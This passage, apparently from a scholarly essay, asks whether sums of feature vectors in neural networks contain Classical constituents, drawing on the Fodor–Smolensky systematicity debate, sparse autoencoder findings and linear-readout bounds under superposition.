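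Guarini argues persuasively that this difference is real, but it does little to settle whether vector encodings contain constituents. A system whose representations contained tokens of all their parts could also process them in a way that no exact symbolic rule captured. The argument also applies only to nonlinear networks. If a network applies a linear operation L to a sum, then L(a + b) = L(a) + L(b), so an account in terms of the added vectors is as exact as one in terms of units.

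### Constituents that explain without being causes

Smolensky later defended his encodings differently. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes him as proposing that mental representations are vectors that encode Classical trees, which are diagrams of how a sentence divides into phrases and words. On Smolensky's account, the constituents in these trees help explain what the system does but do not cause it.

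A fact can explain an outcome without causing it. For example, if a caretaker fails to arrange 23 chairs in several equal rows, the explanation is that 23 is a prime number. Similarly, knowing that a vector encoded the tree for "Jack loves Jill" might let someone predict and understand what the network would do with it, even though only the activations and weights had any effect.

Fodor dismissed this as a free lunch, because Smolensky wanted the explanatory benefits of Classical constituents without having to put the constituents in the machine. The complaint has some merit. We understand why the caretaker's problem depends on arithmetic, because there really are 23 chairs in the room. We would also need to understand why the network's behaviour depends on the tree. If it does so because somebody chose the weights to make the outputs fit the tree, then the weights seem to explain the behaviour.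 But the tree may still be the only compact description of what the weights do, and for many scientific purposes that would count as an explanation.

Smolensky's answer to the 1990 paper was sixty-seven pages long. McLaughlin (1997) gave only a partial reply in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, for lack of space.

### Codes, coins and sound waves

Lormand grants that some of the vectors in Smolensky's and similar models have no symbolic parts. He argues that this does not make the models counterexamples to the language of thought, because the theory does not require every mental symbol to be complex.

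Lormand imagines homunculi who reason by writing sentences on tiny blackboards. When the boards fill up, they replace the sentences with short codes, and whenever they need to reason with a sentence, they convert its code back. The codes have no syntactic parts, but the homunculi clearly use a language. He thinks that networks with encodings like Smolensky's are in the same position. Suppose a network has stored the belief that there is a cup with coffee and white sugar. To use this belief to plan breakfast, it has to recover symbols for the cup, the coffee and the sugar, and keep track of what is in what. The recovered symbols, along with whatever records their relations, make up a complex symbol with parts.

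Lormand argues that if a designer skipped the recovery by connecting one code directly to another, the network would lose the ability to apply a general rule, such as "if I want some X and there is some in container Y, find Y", to both coffee in cups and tea in bags, and would have to learn each case separately. This is an argument about what networks must do, not a finding about any particular network. It assumes that a process can apply a general rule only by first producing separate tokens of the parts. Someone who thinks processes can respond to a component within a vector would reject that assumption.

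Lormand also considers representations that combine without occupying different places, which is the case closest to a sum. He borrows an example from Martin Davies of a drinks machine that takes four kinds of coin. Round coins produce coffee and square ones tea. Red coins add milk and blue ones leave it out. Because the machine responds separately to shape and colour, Davies counts the insertion of a coin as a syntactically complex state. Lormand disagrees because he holds that syntactic parts must be parts in space or time, and a coin's roundness is in the same place as its redness.

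He notes that Fodor and McLaughlin seem to have adopted a weaker requirement in 1990 than Fodor had before, and he thinks the language-of-thought hypothesis becomes nearly trivial if constituents need not be parts in space or time. The coins show why, since a coin that is round and red is always round, and so its roundness seems to satisfy the 1990 wording, on which a constituent must occur whenever the whole does. If roundness and redness can be Classical constituents of a coin, it is hard to see why the projections of a network's state on two perpendicular feature directions could not be Classical constituents of that state. With the stronger requirement, Fodor and McLaughlin's first step is true of sums over shared units, but it rests on a demand for separate locations that needs a defence. With the weaker requirement, the first step is probably false of some sums.

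Lormand thinks connectionists could make little use of combinations like the coins. A single unit has only two suitable properties at any moment, its activation and its threshold, so it could combine two ideas at most. A group of units has more properties, but he locates each property at its own unit, which makes them spatial parts again. He contrasts this with Wayne Davis's suggestion that thoughts might combine like sound waves. An oboe could stand for John, a trumpet for Mary and a drum for loving, and all three could sound at once in the same air. Lormand accepts that such a system could explain systematicity without a language of thought, if it could cope with so many sounds at once. But he says patterns of activation have to combine like particles, not waves.

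That conclusion fails to account for feature directions. When features share units, each one spreads over the whole group, and their contributions add at every unit much as sound pressures add at every point in a room. The triangular network from earlier has three features in two units, so a network can have more feature directions than units. Interference, the cacophony that Lormand mentions, limits how many it can have. By his own standard, a network that reasoned with such sums would have representations that combine without syntactic parts. Another problem he raises would remain, which is that an object cannot be in the same state twice. The sentence "John loves Mary more than Sally loves Harry" uses "loves" twice, but adding the vector for "loves" twice only doubles its length.

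### The argument from necessity

Fodor and McLaughlin have another argument that does not depend on whether untokened components can be causes. They hold that it is a law of nature that anyone who can think aRb (John loves Mary) can think bRa (Mary loves John). A Classical system has to token a, R and b to represent either thought, so they say that a system able to represent one must be able to represent the other. Smolensky could wire a network so that it represents aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but he could equally wire one that represents aRb if and only if it represents something unrelated, such as zSq or *The Last of the Mohicans*. They conclude that an architecture that merely permits systematicity does not explain it.

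David Chalmers answered that this argument relies on the wrong counterfactuals. A network with different weights might not be systematic, but a conventional computer with a different program might not be either. The fair comparison is between what a particular network could represent and what a particular Classical system could.

Guarini makes a similar point about the word "architecture". If a connectionist architecture is any non-Classical system that runs in parallel on many units, then the term covers unsystematic systems. Smolensky's architecture is more specific. It represents aRb by adding products of fillers and roles, and it applies the same operations whatever the fillers are, so if it has vectors for a, R, b and the roles, it can also represent bRa.

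Hadley attacks the Classical half of the comparison. A system that tokens "a", "R" and "b" whenever it tokens "aRb" may still be unable to put them in another order. A clerk who can only copy out "Jack loves Jill" writes all three words every time but cannot write "Jill loves Jack". The Classical explanation therefore also needs algorithms that rearrange constituents. Smolensky had gone further and complained that classicists simply stipulate systematicity. Hadley thinks this is unfair, because programs for processing natural language contain many algorithms of roughly the right kind. But if classicists may assume suitable algorithms, connectionists may assume suitable weights. Evolution could have produced either mechanism, and neither is more arbitrary.

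Researchers also dispute how strong the law is. Hadley points to evidence that children are not strongly systematic when they first learn a language. He restricts the claim to thinking and understanding, since someone may well be able to believe that Kim sees a tree but not that a tree sees Kim. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) replies to critics who deny that thought is systematic at all, and maintains that connectionists still have to meet the challenge.

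Chalmers, Guarini and Hadley seem to defeat the claim that Classical systems are systematic by necessity and networks only by luck. Lormand adds a reason to think that distributed networks are better placed than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed. If the thoughts aRb and bRa each had their own unit, nothing would guarantee that a mind with one unit had the other. But if they are different patterns over the same units, any network that can produce one already has the hardware for the other. We still have to explain why the network can produce both patterns, which Lormand calls a programming problem.

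That problem is harder for learned features than for Smolensky's encoding. His operations guarantee the recombinations because he specified them in advance. When a network learns its own feature directions, any two can be added mathematically, but the network may never produce their sum, or may not process it sensibly if it does. And if the features are just JOHN, LOVES and MARY, a plain sum gives the same state for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". The network could then represent one exactly when it could represent the other, but only because it could not distinguish them.

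### If the tokening premise goes

One could reject the first step by holding that a sum does token its features, perhaps as projections. The argument that the features cannot be causes would then lack its first premise. But the original dilemma would return, because Fodor and McLaughlin could still ask whether the network's processes are sensitive to those tokens.

Another response is to agree with Aydede that syntactic structure does not require tokens. The argument that constituents cannot be causes if they are not tokened then no longer matters, but the connectionist has to show which property of the vector drives the process instead.

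Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique decomposition, and this objection applies either way. Many different pairs of vectors have the same sum, so it is unclear what makes one pair the components. Guarini answers that strings have the same problem. One could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", but a Classical system is built to find words, which rules this division out. Smolensky's network is likewise built to find fillers and roles, and its designer knows which vectors went in. This is a good answer for a network whose designer chose the vectors, but nobody chose them in a trained network, so something else has to determine the decomposition.

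## Whether a sum determines which vectors were added

A sum does not determine which vectors were added, just as the number 10 does not determine which two numbers were added to get it. For any vectors v and u, v = u + (v − u). Every state of a network is therefore the sum of RED and some vector, of SQUARE and some vector, and so on for any other vector. If one decomposition of a trained network's state is the real one, something about the network must make it so.

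Limiting the summands to a fixed list of feature directions is not enough. In the triangular network from earlier, the directions a for RED, b for SQUARE and c for LARGE add up to zero, so

a + b = −c.

The state for a small red square is exactly the state for LARGE at strength −1. Because the three directions cancel, one can also raise all three strengths by the same amount t without changing the state:

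a + b = (1 + t)a + (1 + t)b + tc.

Setting t to 0 gives RED and SQUARE, setting it to −1 gives LARGE at strength −1, and setting it to 1 gives RED and SQUARE each at strength 2 with LARGE at strength 1. Someone who chose the description with the fewest active features would pick the wrong one, since −c uses one feature and a + b uses two.

### Forbidding negative strengths

An obvious repair is to require that no strength be negative, which rules out −c and every other description in which t is below zero. A picture can contain more or less red, but it is unclear what minus one unit of red would be. But the requirement is a substantive claim about features, because LARGE at −1 could well mean "small", and the square is small. A theorist who forbids negative strengths needs a separate feature for small things.

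Ruling out negative strengths still leaves infinitely many descriptions, one for each t ≥ 0. A large red square also still gives the same state as a blank screen, and neither description uses a negative strength.

In this network, if we also require that at most two features be active, each state has only one description that meets both requirements. One can find it by taking any description of the state and subtracting its smallest strength from all three. But this description is wrong for some inputs. If RED has strength 3, SQUARE 2 and LARGE 1, the subtraction leaves 2, 1 and 0, so the description omits LARGE.

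Even this depends on where the three directions lie. Suppose instead that RED is (1, 0), BLUE is (0, 1) and PURPLE is (0.6, 0.8). Then PURPLE at strength 1 is the same state as RED at strength 0.6 plus BLUE at strength 0.8. The state has two descriptions, even though neither has a negative strength or more than two active features.

### Few enough features at once

A tighter limit on the number of active features removes the ambiguity, whether the strengths are positive or negative. If at most k features are ever active and every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, then different assignments of strengths to features always give different states.

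To prove this, suppose two codes, each with at most k active features, give the same state. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero strengths, and the directions weighted by those strengths add up to zero. But a weighted sum of independent directions is zero only if every weight is zero, so the two codes are the same.

Any two directions of the triangle are independent but all three are not, so this result covers the triangle only when one feature is active at a time. For it to cover two at a time, any four directions must be independent, which requires at least four units. If feature number n has the direction (1, n, n², n³), any four of the directions are independent, however many features there are. Four units could therefore hold a thousand features without ambiguity, as long as no more than two were active at a time.

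Such a network would be useless in practice, because the directions for features 999 and 1,000 are almost parallel and the slightest noise would make them impossible to tell apart. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) therefore require a margin: for some fixed γ above zero, any combination of up to 2k directions must be at least γ times as long as its list of strengths. Two codes that differ by a given amount then produce states that differ by at least γ times that amount.

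A network can meet conditions of this kind with few units. According to Klindt and colleagues, one can recover a code with K active features out of N, with high probability, if the number of units exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). For ten active features out of a million, K log(N/K) is about 115 using natural logarithms. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) add in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that randomly drawn directions usually suffice. However, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

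A state's decomposition is therefore unique relative to a list of directions and a limit, k, on how many features are active, neither of which addition provides. If the network sometimes has more than k features active, uniqueness is not guaranteed for those states, and we can't tell from a state alone whether it is one of them.

### When nobody supplies the directions

In a trained network the directions are also unknown, but sparsity can help us find them too. If we plot thousands of states of a two-unit network in which usually only RED or only SQUARE is active, most of the points will fall along two lines, one for each feature direction. If both features are usually active, the points spread out and the lines are harder to see.

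Klindt and colleagues argue for unique features in two stages. They start with an identifiability theorem, which concerns when observations determine the hidden quantities behind them. The theorem comes from earlier work by Patrik Reizinger and others, and assumes that hidden variables generate the data in a particular clustered way. If a network learns to classify such data and reaches the best possible score on its training objective, its state is a linear function of the hidden variables, so each variable contributes along a fixed direction. But the states alone are not yet enough to identify these directions, because a linear function can mix the variables in any proportions. The second stage uses sparsity to undo the mixing. If few variables are active at once, sparse coding should recover them up to their order and scale. This remaining ambiguity is harmless, since neither the numbering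 of the features nor the unit of strength matters.

The two stages do not fit together yet. As Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the identifiability theorem assumes as many hidden variables as units, whereas the sparse-coding stage is meant to handle more variables than units. The theorem also concerns dense variables on a sphere, not sparse ones in ordinary space, and real networks may not reach the best possible score. Klindt and colleagues also concede that the assumption that a definite set of hidden variables generated the data is somewhat controversial. For a philosopher this may be the largest assumption, because it comes close to supposing that the world is already divided into features.

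Peng and colleagues prove a theorem that does not depend on how the data arose. They define a dictionary as a set of directions with a rule that assigns their strengths for every input. The theorem assumes that a single dictionary, with M directions and at most K active at a time, reproduces every state of the network exactly. It also assumes that no strength is negative and that the margin condition holds for combinations of up to 2K directions. Finally, every set of K features must occur together in the inputs, and their strengths must vary too much to fit into any finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

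A second dictionary that also reproduces every state exactly and meets its own version of the margin condition needs at least K active features, however many directions it has. If it has fewer than M directions, it must sometimes use at least 2K features for a single input. If it matches the original in both the number of directions and the number of active features, it is the original with its entries in a different order. Peng and colleagues call this rigidity. It does not rule out dictionaries with more than M directions that use K or more features at a time.

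An example from Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, shows why the theorem needs the assumption of richness. A network represents shapes in three colours and three forms. One dictionary has six entries, such as "blue" and "square", and uses two of them per picture. Another has nine, such as "blue square", and uses one. If blue and square are always at strength 1 when present, the dictionary of nine reproduces every state with fewer active features. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes richness, and here the strengths never vary. If they do vary, the dictionary of nine fails, because one direction for "blue square" cannot match a state that is strongly blue and only faintly square. The graded strengths that made it hard to say what counts as a token of RED are therefore also what makes blue and square the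 units, rather than blue square.

Richness also fails when one feature implies another. Any text about spaniels is about dogs, so SPANIEL is never active without DOG. Let their directions be s and d, and suppose that a text has DOG at strength 1 and SPANIEL at 0.5. Then

d + 0.5s = 1.5d + 0.5(s − d).

One can therefore replace the SPANIEL direction with s − d, raise the strength of DOG to compensate, and get the same states. Peng and colleagues regard the two versions as equivalent because each feature is active in the same cases in both. That is good enough for many purposes, but less satisfying for someone who wants to identify the token of SPANIEL with the state's component along a direction, since there are many directions to choose from.

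The theorem also does not show that any network has such a dictionary. Peng and colleagues remark that the conclusion is so strong that it might even count as evidence against the hypothesis it starts from. Whether the hypothesis is true is an empirical question, which researchers investigate mainly with sparse autoencoders.

### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the states of a larger one. Its encoder multiplies a state by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves a long list of strengths. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds the resulting vectors. Training adjusts both halves so that the sum is close to the original state and few strengths are above zero. Some versions penalise positive strengths during training, while TopK keeps only the k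 largest. Each learned feature is called a latent, and the researcher chooses the number of latents in advance.

Leask and colleagues asked whether the latents are canonical units, meaning unique, complete and atomic. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. When they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, the smaller one often reconstructed the states better, so it had missed something entirely. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in the dictionary of 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

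To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had learned. The first had 49,152 latents and the second had 2,304, about four of which were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

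These breakdowns explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so much of the Einstein direction is not the sum of its supposed parts. Even a perfect breakdown would not show that the network lacks a unit for Einstein. Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that being unmarried is no part of the word "bachelor", and being German may be related to EINSTEIN in the same way. The more damaging result is that dictionaries of different sizes divide the same states differently. Leask and colleagues trace some of this to the training objective, which rewards merging "blue" and "square" into one latent because fewer latents are then active. They studied only two language models and did not include the largest autoencoders.

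The features an autoencoder learns depend on its random seed as well as its size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. An algorithm then paired the latents of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

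Even with nine autoencoders, each trained from a different seed, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one dictionary. Many of these latents looked meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Being interpretable is therefore poor evidence that a feature belongs to the single correct decomposition. The instability depends on the method. Autoencoders that used a penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with a penalty had found over 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the space of states, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

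That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. They attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima, so that different starting points lead to different solutions. The autoencoders could therefore miss a unique decomposition even if one exists. Klindt and colleagues suspect this, arguing that the encoder is too simple to recover sparse codes optimally. In simulations where Liu and colleagues knew the true features, autoencoders that had access to those features in training recovered them almost perfectly, provided they had enough units, while ordinary autoencoders recovered them only in part. Instability is therefore weak evidence that no unique decomposition exists, but it does prevent anyone from identifying an existing dictionary as the one the theorems describe.

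The disagreement is also uneven across features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or, for a smaller group, in almost none. Removing some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

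Taken together, the unstable directions occupied roughly the same region of the state space in every run, though the axes within it differed from run to run. This is what one would expect if the network had something definite there that no single set of directions captured. But the region is large, with an effective size of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so agreement about the region is much less informative than agreement about directions would be.

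Peng and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that an autoencoder that is too small will recover the most common features first, so many of its latents should reappear in every larger one. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the directions found with 4,096 latents had a match at all five larger sizes. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions also matched between autoencoders trained on different data, compared with at most 15 per cent for a standard method that does not use sparsity.

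Peng and colleagues think that splitting and merging are a temporary stage as dictionaries grow. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the letter "a" responded to 96 per cent of the test items that began with "ab". At 2,048, the best latent for "a" responded to only 24 per cent of them, because a separate latent had merged "a" with "ab". At 131,072, the general feature returned and responded to 95 per cent. In this example, the loss disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, which suggests that the merging came from too strict a limit on the number of active features.

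This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the results on random seeds, since large dictionaries can still disagree a lot when 70 per cent of a small one matches. The analysis of merged latents also treats the features of the largest dictionary as the true atoms, which is the claim in dispute. And the tests used embeddings of whole texts from two models, not the internal states of a model that generates text.

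### Features that need a plane

So far each summand has been a direction with a strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some summands have more than one dimension. They grouped similar autoencoder directions into clusters and looked at the part of the state that each cluster reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one cluster's reconstruction, and the months did the same in another's.

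Treating the two coordinates of a point on a circle as two ordinary features requires choosing a pair of axes, and nothing favours one pair over another. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees changes Monday's coordinates on the circle of weekdays but leaves the circle the same. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. By this definition, a weekday's position on its circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows down the other, whereas the latitude and longitude of a place form a reducible feature because they can vary independently.

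One proposal is that a state is a sum of irreducible features, each in its own line, plane or larger subspace. A state might then determine its component in the weekday plane without determining which vectors in that plane were added to produce it. This would also explain why different autoencoders learn different directions in some regions, since each has to cover the circle of weekdays with a handful of straight directions and can place the first one anywhere. A defender of constituents could accept this and say that the token of MONDAY is a position in the plane. Features in the same plane would then exclude one another, as the positions of a dial do.

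The evidence for irreducible features is suggestive but fairly thin. The definition depends on statistics, so a feature of the same network could be irreducible relative to one body of text and reducible relative to another. Engels and colleagues had to relax the definition to make irreducibility a matter of degree, and they do not know why they found so few interpretable cases. They report that changing a state's position on the circle changes the model's answers to questions about days. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce curved shapes just by being active together in certain patterns.

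The points between the days are also in dispute. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lay further towards Tuesday than "very early on Monday", as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) describes a test of the alternative, that the surrounding text shifts the representation of a day without moving it around the circle. The test takes ordinary passages that end in a weekday, substitutes each of the seven days in turn, and compares the resulting states.

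### Unique factors that are not there

If some network's states have exactly one sparse decomposition into features, that would answer the objection that the summands are arbitrary. The states would also have a privileged division into parts, which pictures lack, and this division would not depend on a designer's intentions or an interpreter's taste.

Even if a state could be written as only one sum of feature vectors, it would not follow that the state contains those vectors. The number 1944 can be written as 24 × 81 or 12 × 162, but its only prime factorization is 2³ × 3⁵. Requiring a sparse code can similarly leave only one way to write a vector as a sum. But when 1944 is used as a Gödel number, the numeral still does not contain the symbols it encodes. Uniqueness limits which combinations could yield a result, but it does not settle whether their parts are tokened, meaning present once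 the result exists.

Tokening may not require a unique decomposition. If a clerk writes "now here" but leaves out the space, the result is "nowhere", which also divides into "no" and "where". The ink still contains a token of "now", although it can be divided into words in two ways. So Fodor and McLaughlin could not establish that a vector lacks constituents just by showing that it has many decompositions, nor could a connectionist establish that it has them by proving that the decomposition is unique.

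## What reading a feature out of a sum shows

Researchers often say that a network's state contains a feature because they can read the feature out of it. The usual method, a linear readout, multiplies each number in the state by a fixed weight, adds the results and often compares the total with a threshold. Because this operation is so simple, it may seem to prove that the feature was already in the state. If it did, the first step of the 1990 argument would be false, because a complex vector would token the vectors that went into it.

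### Signal and interference

A linear readout has a readout vector r, with one weight for each unit, and its result is the dot product of r with the state. The dot product of r with a sum is the sum of its dot products with the separate vectors:

r · (z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …) = z₁(r · w₁) + z₂(r · w₂) + …

If r is meant to measure feature 1, the first term on the right is the signal and everything after it is interference.

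In the triangular network, the obvious readout vector for RED is its own direction, a. For a small red square, the reading is

a · (a + b) = a · a + a · b = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

RED has a signal of 1 and interference of −1/2 from SQUARE, so its reading is 1/2. LARGE has no signal, but RED and SQUARE each interfere by −1/2, so its reading is −1.

The 1/4 threshold works for up to two active features. When all three are active, the interference on each reading is −1, which cancels the signal and leaves 0, the same reading as for a blank screen.

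Choosing a different readout vector would not help. Because a + b + c = 0, any readout vector's responses to the three directions add up to zero. If its response to RED is 1, its responses to SQUARE and LARGE must add up to −1.

When the feature directions are linearly independent, the right readout vector can remove interference completely. Suppose RED is (1, 0) and WARM is (0.6, 0.8). Reading RED with its own direction picks up 0.6 of interference from WARM. Reading with (1, −0.75) instead gives 1 for RED and 0 for WARM.

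Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore distinguish a feature's representation vector, which goes into the sum, from its probe vector, which reads the feature out. They prove that the two can be almost perpendicular, even while the representation vectors of different features all point in nearly the same direction. In their example, they add one large component to every representation vector and another, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe vector. These components make up most of each vector's length but hardly affect the readings. Such examples are impossible if all the vectors must have a length close to 1.

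The direction that reads RED best may be quite different from that of the vector the network added. This makes it hard to identify the token of RED with whatever a successful readout measures.

### When a threshold is sure to work

The worst possible interference gives a general condition for thresholds. Suppose that each feature direction has length 1 and serves as its own readout vector, that at most k features are active, each at strength 1, and that the dot product of any two directions lies between −μ and μ.

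A feature that is present contributes 1 to its own reading. The other k − 1 active features can lower the reading by at most μ each, so it is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. An absent feature contributes nothing, and the k active features can raise its reading to at most kμ. Some threshold separates present features from absent ones if

kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, or equivalently μ < 1/(2k − 1).

For a threshold to be guaranteed to work with five active features, the overlaps must be below 1/9. If they are at most 0.1, a present feature reads at least 0.6 and an absent one at most 0.5, so a threshold of 0.55 works. If a sixth feature becomes active, a present feature might read only 0.5 and an absent one might read 0.6, so no threshold is guaranteed to work.

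Some networks violate this condition and still have a good threshold. With two active features, the condition requires overlaps below 1/3 in size, but those in the triangle are 1/2. The triangle still has a good threshold because its interference is always negative, so it never makes an absent feature look present.

The condition is stricter when features are active at different strengths. If the weakest active feature has strength s and the strongest has strength 1, the overlaps must be below s/(2k − 1). For example, detecting a feature at a tenth of full strength among four others requires overlaps below 1/90.

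### How many units readout needs

Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", so that a neuron in the next layer can select a feature in a single step. Garg and colleagues showed that a network can represent features linearly without making them accessible in this way.

A sum of features can have a unique decomposition even when a linear readout cannot recover one of its terms. Suppose one unit holds three features, each fully on or fully off, which add 1, 2 and 4 to its activation. The total determines which features are on. For instance, a total of 5 can only mean the first and the third. But the first feature is on exactly when the total is odd, and a linear readout cannot detect it because no threshold separates the odd totals from the even ones.

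The general question of how many units a network needs belongs to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a small number of measurements. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as arguably just compressed sensing and the related theory of frames applied to neural representations. The earlier result that a number of units proportional to k log(m/k) is enough to recover k active features out of m comes from this field. But to recover them, the decoder has to search all the lists of strengths that would produce the state for the one whose absolute values have the smallest total.

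Linear readout needs more units than nonlinear recovery. Garg and colleagues require every reading to be within a fixed error ε of the true strength, for every input with at most k active features. They prove that about k² log m units are enough and that, whatever the representation and probe vectors, at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the number of units needed for linear readout, but only about doubles the number needed for nonlinear recovery.

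Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m units are enough by choosing the directions at random. A coin toss sets each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of units. The dot product of two directions is then an average of d coin tosses, each counted as 1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. The chance that it exceeds μ shrinks so quickly as d grows that, with about (log m)/μ² units, all the pairs probably stay below μ. The total interference from k features stays below ε if each contributes at most ε/k, and setting μ to ε/k produces the k².

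The number of units this proof requires grows slowly with the number of features stored, but much faster with the number active together. For a million features with at most five active, about 5,200 units give random directions at least a 99 per cent chance of keeping every overlap below 1/9. For a billion features, still with at most five active, about 7,500 units are enough. If ten of the million features can be active, the figure rises to about 23,000.

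The proof that readout needs nearly this many units starts from a table of every probe's response to every feature. An ideal table would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, would be m. With d units, the rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that even an approximation of the ideal table must have fairly high rank. So if d is too small, every large enough group of features includes a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Garg and colleagues use a result from graph theory to show that there must then be many such pairs, and that some probe gets this much interference from at least 2k features. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and when k of those are active together, the error exceeds ε.

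Adding a threshold does not remove this limit. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, when the readout only has to put each one on the correct side of a threshold. The bound also holds if the readout adds a constant and passes the result through an increasing function, as an ordinary artificial neuron does.

### Almost every sum

These bounds cover the worst case, in which all the active features interfere in the same direction. Usually some of the interference is positive and some negative, and much of it cancels. The total interference from k features then tends to grow in proportion to √k instead of k.

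Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, uses this to prove a more favourable result. Fix which k features are active, and then draw all the directions at random. Without noise, every reading is within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of units is at least

(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of units required grows in proportion to k rather than k². For five active features out of a million, an error below 1/2 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 765 units, compared with 5,200 for the guarantee that covers every combination. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 24 active features out of as many as 4,096, in up to 512 dimensions. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached what a refined version of the theory predicts.

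However, the guarantee for the 765 units is weaker. Each combination of features has at least a 99 per cent chance of being readable, but one set of directions may not work for all of them. There are about 8 × 10²⁷ ways to choose five features from a million, and once the directions are fixed, the guarantee allows an average of 1 per cent of these combinations to fail.

Fodor and McLaughlin require a Classical constituent to occur whenever the complex representation does, so a readout that works for 99 per cent of sums doesn't show that a constituent is present in all of them. Systematicity is largely about unfamiliar combinations, so it isn't enough for a defender of constituents to answer that a network only has to handle the combinations it forms, and that training may arrange the directions so that these are easy to read. Vompa gives the example of Christmas and December, whose directions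 may be similar and so reinforce each other when both are active. A readout that must also work for Christmas in July can't depend on this reinforcement.

There is also some evidence that a single linear step misses features in real models. Vompa trained several sparse autoencoders on states of the language model Qwen3-4B and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when the autoencoders' reconstructions replaced the original states. The loss rose by about 0.100 with a standard one-step encoder and by 0.041 with an encoder that repeatedly picks out a feature and subtracts it before picking the next. But another iterative encoder did no better than the one-step version, and more iterations made it worse. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong features that are best removed first, and concedes that the link between the theory and language models remains speculative.

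### Why readability might amount to tokening

If a network has enough units and few enough active features for a threshold to work every time, RED makes the same difference to the readout whatever else is active, as one would expect if RED were really in the state. In the triangular network, adding RED's vector a to the state always raises the reading for RED by exactly 1, and interference from other features changes only the starting value. The reading goes from 0 to 1 if the screen was blank, from −1/2 to 1/2 if SQUARE was on, and from −1 to 0 if SQUARE and LARGE were both on.

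A Gödel numeral has nothing comparable. Finding the 5 in 1944 means dividing again and again, and the number of divisions depends on the numeral. The trouble isn't that Gödel numbering multiplies, since taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log 1944 = 3 log 2 + 5 log 3.

A unit with this activation would hold a sum from which one could still recover both 3 and 5, but no fixed weight and threshold would detect either. An ordinary sum of feature vectors in a suitable network therefore differs importantly from a Gödel numeral, because a simple process can respond to its parts more easily.

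Needing an operation to read a feature out of a sum also doesn't show that the feature is absent from the sum, because finding a word on a card requires an operation too. A simple scanner might look for "red" by multiplying the darkness of each spot in part of the card by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. This is a linear readout, and the word was on the card before the scanner performed it.

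The scanner also casts doubt on Fodor and McLaughlin's analogy of the printer who has only the title of a prayer. A single neuron can read a linearly readable feature using only the vector. If a fixed operation can detect a feature in every sum, the feature is hard to dismiss as imaginary.

### Directions that nobody added

One objection is that a readout creates a new token instead of finding one already in the sum. When RED drives a unit in the next layer above its threshold, that unit's activity is a natural candidate for a token of RED, and it has its own place in the network. Van Gelder made a similar point about the person who looks at 1944 and thinks of 5. But forming a new token doesn't show whether the sum already contained one. Someone who reads "red" on a card also forms a new token, in the mind, even though the card already contained the word.

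A more damaging objection is that readout works just as well for directions that nobody added. In the triangular network, a + b has length 1 and can serve as a readout vector. When only RED is on, the reading is

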